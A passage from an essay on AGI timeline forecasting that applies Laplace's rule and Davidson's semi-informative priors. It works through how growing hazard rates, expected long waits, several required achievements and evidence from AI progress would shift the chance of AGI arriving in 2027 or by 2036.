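Research can work this way too, since people learn from a failed method what not to try again. Research also produces tools and knowledge that make later attempts possible. For example, luck could not have produced an atomic bomb in 1930. Davidson points out that nobody knew about the strong nuclear force then, but physicists had built the bomb by 1945.

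A critic of Epoch AI's explainer raised the same objection with the example of the light bulb. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without making one. By the early nineteenth century people were making expensive, short-lived electric lights, and dozens of designs followed before Thomas Edison's. Another reader replied that Edison found his filament by testing thousands of materials, with roughly the same chance of success each time.

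The assumptions of a constant chance and of cumulative progress are both right, but for different lengths of time. A constant chance describes Edison's search for a filament reasonably well, since the rest of the design was fairly settled by then, but it doesn't fit the whole history of electric lighting. Seventy years of AI research looks more like that whole history, because the computers and the main methods have changed several times.

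Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic, and Epoch AI calls it a somewhat dubious assumption. But Davidson argues that his framework doesn't need the assumption to be literally true, because a forecaster can start from a distribution over how long AGI will take and ignore the trials.

For Laplace's rule, this distribution gives the *n*th year a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)), as judged before the first trial, which is 1/2 for the first year, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The keys could have been in one drawer all along, and the searcher's forecasts would still be exactly those of Laplace's rule if she gave the drawers these probabilities and the chest had no last drawer. After seventy empty drawers, she gives the next one a 1 in 72 chance.

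Her estimate falls because she doesn't know how far she might have to look, and each empty drawer is evidence that the keys are a long way down. So anyone who objects to a constant chance has to object instead to this distribution, in which AGI is most likely to arrive in the first year and less likely in each later year than in the one before.

In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson objected to the shape of Davidson's distribution. The model's chances start high and then fall, but Hanson worried that the true distribution might be a lump, with most of the probability around some middle period. The two would then differ most at early dates. Hanson was therefore more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate a median than to estimate the chance of an early arrival, which was Davidson's main interest.

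A bell curve for AGI's arrival date, centred on the start of 2070 with a standard deviation of twenty years, gives a 0.2 percent chance for 2027 if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026. That is a seventh of the 1 in 72 that Laplace's rule gives. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2070, the curve gives a 4 percent chance for that year, while Laplace's rule gives 0.9 percent. With a lump centred on 2030 instead, Laplace's figure for 2027 would be much too low. So knowing that the distribution is a lump doesn't tell us whether 1 in 72 is too high or too low.

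### If the chance grows with time

A simple way to include cumulative progress is to let the rate at which AGI might arrive grow as a power of the time since 1956. Suppose the total hazard over the first T years is λT^k, where λ is unknown. If k is 1, the rate is constant. If k is 2, the rate in 2026 is twice what it was in 1991, and if k is 3, it is four times as high.

For a given λ, the chance of no AGI in T years is e^(−λT^k). With a flat prior on λ, the calculation is the same as for a constant rate, except that T^k takes the place of T. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive in the next t years is then:

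(1 + t/T)^(−k)

The table uses this formula with seventy failed years.

| How the rate has grown | k | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1.4% | 12.5% | 70 years |
| In proportion to time | 2 | 2.8% | 23.4% | 29 years |
| With the square of time | 3 | 4.2% | 33.0% | 18 years |

If progress has steadily raised the chance of success, Laplace's figure for next year may be too low by a factor of two or three. Nobody knows the right value of k or can infer it from the record. The formula is the same as for a constant rate with k virtual successes. If a forecaster prefers Jeffreys' half a virtual success and also thinks the rate has grown in proportion to time, the two changes cancel and her estimate is again 1 in 71.

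Assuming cumulative progress gives a higher forecast than assuming a constant chance, but the forecast still falls every year. With k at 3, it was 9.4 percent for 1987 and is 4.2 percent for 2027. For any fixed λ, the rate rose more than fivefold between those dates, but the forecaster's estimate of λ fell by a factor of almost thirteen, because forty more years of failure are strong evidence against a rate that grows so quickly.

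This is partly because the flat prior gives the forecaster no initial reason to expect a long wait. Suppose she thought in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of taking more than a century. One prior that expresses this makes the weight on λ fall off exponentially, so that the chance of no AGI in the first T years is

100^k/(100^k + T^k)

If k is 2, her yearly chance rises from 0.56 percent for 1987 to 0.94 percent for 2027, reaches about 1 percent in the 2050s, and then falls. Similarly, if someone's keys are probably in one of the first hundred drawers, each empty drawer at first raises the chance that the next one holds them, but once the search has taken longer than expected, each empty drawer lowers that chance.

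| Rate | Flat prior, chance in 2027 | Century expected, chance in 2027 | Century expected, chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.4% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| In proportion to time | 2.8% | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| With the square of time | 4.2% | 1.1% | 11.2% |

The two main corrections to Laplace's rule therefore work in opposite directions, since expecting a long wait lowers the forecast and allowing for cumulative progress raises it. In this example the combined figures are somewhat below Laplace's, but a forecaster who expected AGI to take fifty years would get figures above Laplace's if k were 2 or 3. Cumulative progress alone doesn't prove that 1 in 72 is too low, because the starting prior may have been too optimistic.

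The forecast can keep rising if there is a point by which AGI will probably have arrived. Davidson considers such a model based on computing power. It starts from the computation needed to run a brain-sized system for long enough to fix its bugs, and ends with the computation evolution used to produce the human brain, about twenty tenfold increases later. He assigns a 20 percent chance to AGI needing more computation than evolution used and spreads the other 80 percent evenly over the twenty increases, so each gets 4 percent.

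If the first ten increases fail, the chance for the next is 4/60, or 6.7 percent. If the first nineteen fail, the chance for the twentieth is 4/24, or 16.7 percent. The chance rises because each failure leaves fewer increases at which AGI could arrive. In 2021 this model gave AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2036 if spending on the largest training run reached $100 million, and 29 percent if it reached $100 billion. But the forecaster has to be confident in the end-point, and an estimate of how much computation evolution used is a weak basis for that confidence.

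### When AGI takes several steps

AGI may also require several separate achievements. Davidson notes that many definitions of AGI list several requirements, such as automating driving, teaching and consulting, or matching people at vision, language, planning and social skills. Under such a definition, a system that meets all but one of the requirements isn't AGI.

He models this by giving each achievement its own unknown chance per year and its own prior. If the achievements are independent, the chance that all of them are complete by some year is the product of their separate chances. For example, if two achievements each have a 50 percent chance of being complete within a century, the chance that both will be is 25 percent.

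This makes AGI very unlikely in the first few years, because researchers would have to complete all the pieces at once. The yearly chance then rises as they have time to finish some of them, and eventually falls again. Davidson finds this more realistic than his basic model, since AGI seems more likely to have arrived in 1970 than in 1957.

To compare the models, he sets their inputs so that each gives AGI about a 25 percent chance of arriving within the first century. After 25 to 50 years, the models with several achievements have higher yearly chances than the basic model. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 in the basic model, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2 percent with one achievement, 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. Adding achievements raises the forecast because the chance for the whole century is fixed, so lowering the probability in the early years raises it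 in later ones. Someone who thinks AGI is less likely within a century if it requires a hundred achievements would need to lower the 25 percent separately.

Davidson also simulated a version in which researchers must complete the steps in order, with at most one step a year. The early chances stay low for longer, and with ten steps the yearly chance overtakes the basic model's after about fifty years. From then on, the two stay within a factor of two of each other. Davidson argues from this that assuming a constant chance matters less than it seems to, though he admits he tried only a few kinds of sequential model and others might differ more.

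The models agree because the forecaster knows only that AGI isn't finished. She doesn't know how many steps are left, and there may be just one.

Suppose AGI needs two independent achievements, researchers have worked on both since 1956, and we apply Laplace's rule to each. Each then has a 70/71 chance of being complete by the end of 2026. If we learn only that they aren't both complete, the chance that exactly one is missing is 99.3 percent. The forecast for the next ten years is therefore almost the same as if AGI had needed only one achievement.

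But if we know that both are missing, each has a 10/81 chance of being completed by the end of 2036, and the chance of completing both is the square of that, or 1.5 percent.

| What the forecaster knows at the end of 2026 | Laplace's rule for each achievement | Even chance of completing each within a century |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two is missing | 12.3% | 3.4% |
| Exactly one is missing | 12.3% | 5.6% |
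| Both are missing | 1.5% | 0.3% |

If two independent achievements are known to be missing, the same arithmetic reduces Davidson's original 20 percent probability of AGI by 2036 to 4 percent, and if three are missing, to 0.8 percent. Davidson leaves this use of the model out of his main estimate because it requires a controversial judgement about how far AI research has got.

These low figures depend heavily on the assumption that the achievements are independent, meaning that completing one quickly is no evidence that the next will be easy, and no single discovery can supply two of them. Davidson calls this assumption fairly unrealistic, but thinks it would make a difference even if it held only roughly and for only two of the achievements. Language models are a good reason to doubt it, because training them to predict text produced many abilities together. If one discovery would supply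 both missing achievements, they count as one and the forecast returns to 12.3 percent.

The 1.5 percent also assumes that researchers have been failing at both achievements for seventy years. If nobody can start on the second until the first is finished, the second has no record of failure. Laplace's rule would then give it an even chance in its first year, and the chance of completing both by the end of 2036 would be 8.9 percent. An even chance in the first year is too high, as it was for AGI in 1957, and applying the rule this way repeats the error for each new step.

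Another academic reviewer thought Davidson had given too little attention to these changes over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, for example, a forecaster would have to recalculate the inputs after each one. The chance could also change for outside reasons, such as a government that opposed AI research. This seems right. The table shows that, with Laplace's rule for each achievement, learning that the first of two missing pieces has just been completed raises the ten-year forecast from 1.5 to 12.3 percent. Someone who hears only that AGI hasn't arrived would lower her forecast that year.

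The same reviewer disliked combining everything into one probability, because a single number hides how little confidence anyone should have in it. He preferred to keep several weighted estimates and choose actions that wouldn't turn out too badly under any estimate with a reasonable weight. For AGI, this could mean preparing for an early arrival even if most estimates put it far away. But he also called Davidson's work the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will be developed.

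### How much evidence it takes to move the prior

A record of failure is of little use when we can measure progress directly. Davidson gives the example of the number of transistors on a chip, which rose steadily enough for people to forecast when it would pass a given level. We also don't need a prior for when the next iPhone will be released if Apple has announced the date. So how useful the 1 in 72 figure is depends on how much we can learn from the progress of AI systems.

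Suppose a forecaster who has studied the latest systems gives AGI a 65 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. That is odds of 65 to 35, while Laplace's rule gives odds of 1 to 71. To get from the rule's odds to hers, what she has seen must be about 130 times as probable if AGI is a year away as if it is further off.

| Starting point | Chance in 2027 before the evidence | Strength of evidence needed to reach 65 percent |
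|---|---|---|
| Rate growing with the square of time, flat prior | 4.2% | 43 times |
| Rate growing in proportion to time, flat prior | 2.8% | 65 times |
| Laplace's rule | 1.4% | 132 times |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 685 times |

A factor of 130 is possible, since a positive result on a good medical test can be that strong. But it is hard to reach here because "further off" includes 2028 and 2029, and the world a year before AGI probably looks a lot like the world two or three years before it.

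Suppose the forecaster had extraordinary evidence that ruled out every arrival date after 2036 but didn't favour any of the remaining years. The rule gives 2027 only about a ninth of the probability for the whole decade, so her chance for 2027 would rise to just 11 percent. If she could rule out every date after 2028, it would still be only 51 percent. To get from Laplace's rule to 65 percent, she needs evidence about the particular year, such as a nearly finished system that already meets most of the definition.

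The best argument that such evidence could exist comes from measures of how long AI systems can work alone, such as the 12 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If this length has grown at a steady rate from model to model, a forecaster can extend the trend, as people did with transistors. If she also knows the length of the tasks AGI would have to complete, she can estimate a date. A steady trend approaching a known target could easily be worth more than a factor of 130, because it would make both earlier and later dates unlikely. A system that can do a day's work would also be surprising if AGI were still five hundred years away.

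The weak point is that nobody knows what length of task would amount to AGI, which also depends on how reliable the system has to be. The tasks that researchers can score automatically may also be the easiest for AI. Running a shop, for example, is harder to score. Progress on the measured tasks could be rapid whether the remaining problems took one year to solve or fifteen.

I find the second argument more convincing for 2027, because a measure of progress can't distinguish one nearby year from the next if we don't know what level corresponds to AGI. But it is a much weaker argument against raising the forecast for the next few decades. Evidence that ruled out every date after 2056, without favouring any year before then, would raise Laplace's probability of AGI by the end of 2036 from 12.3 to 42 percent. Raising it from 12.3 to 65 percent would take evidence only about 13 times as probable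 if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't, which is a tenth of the strength needed for 2027.
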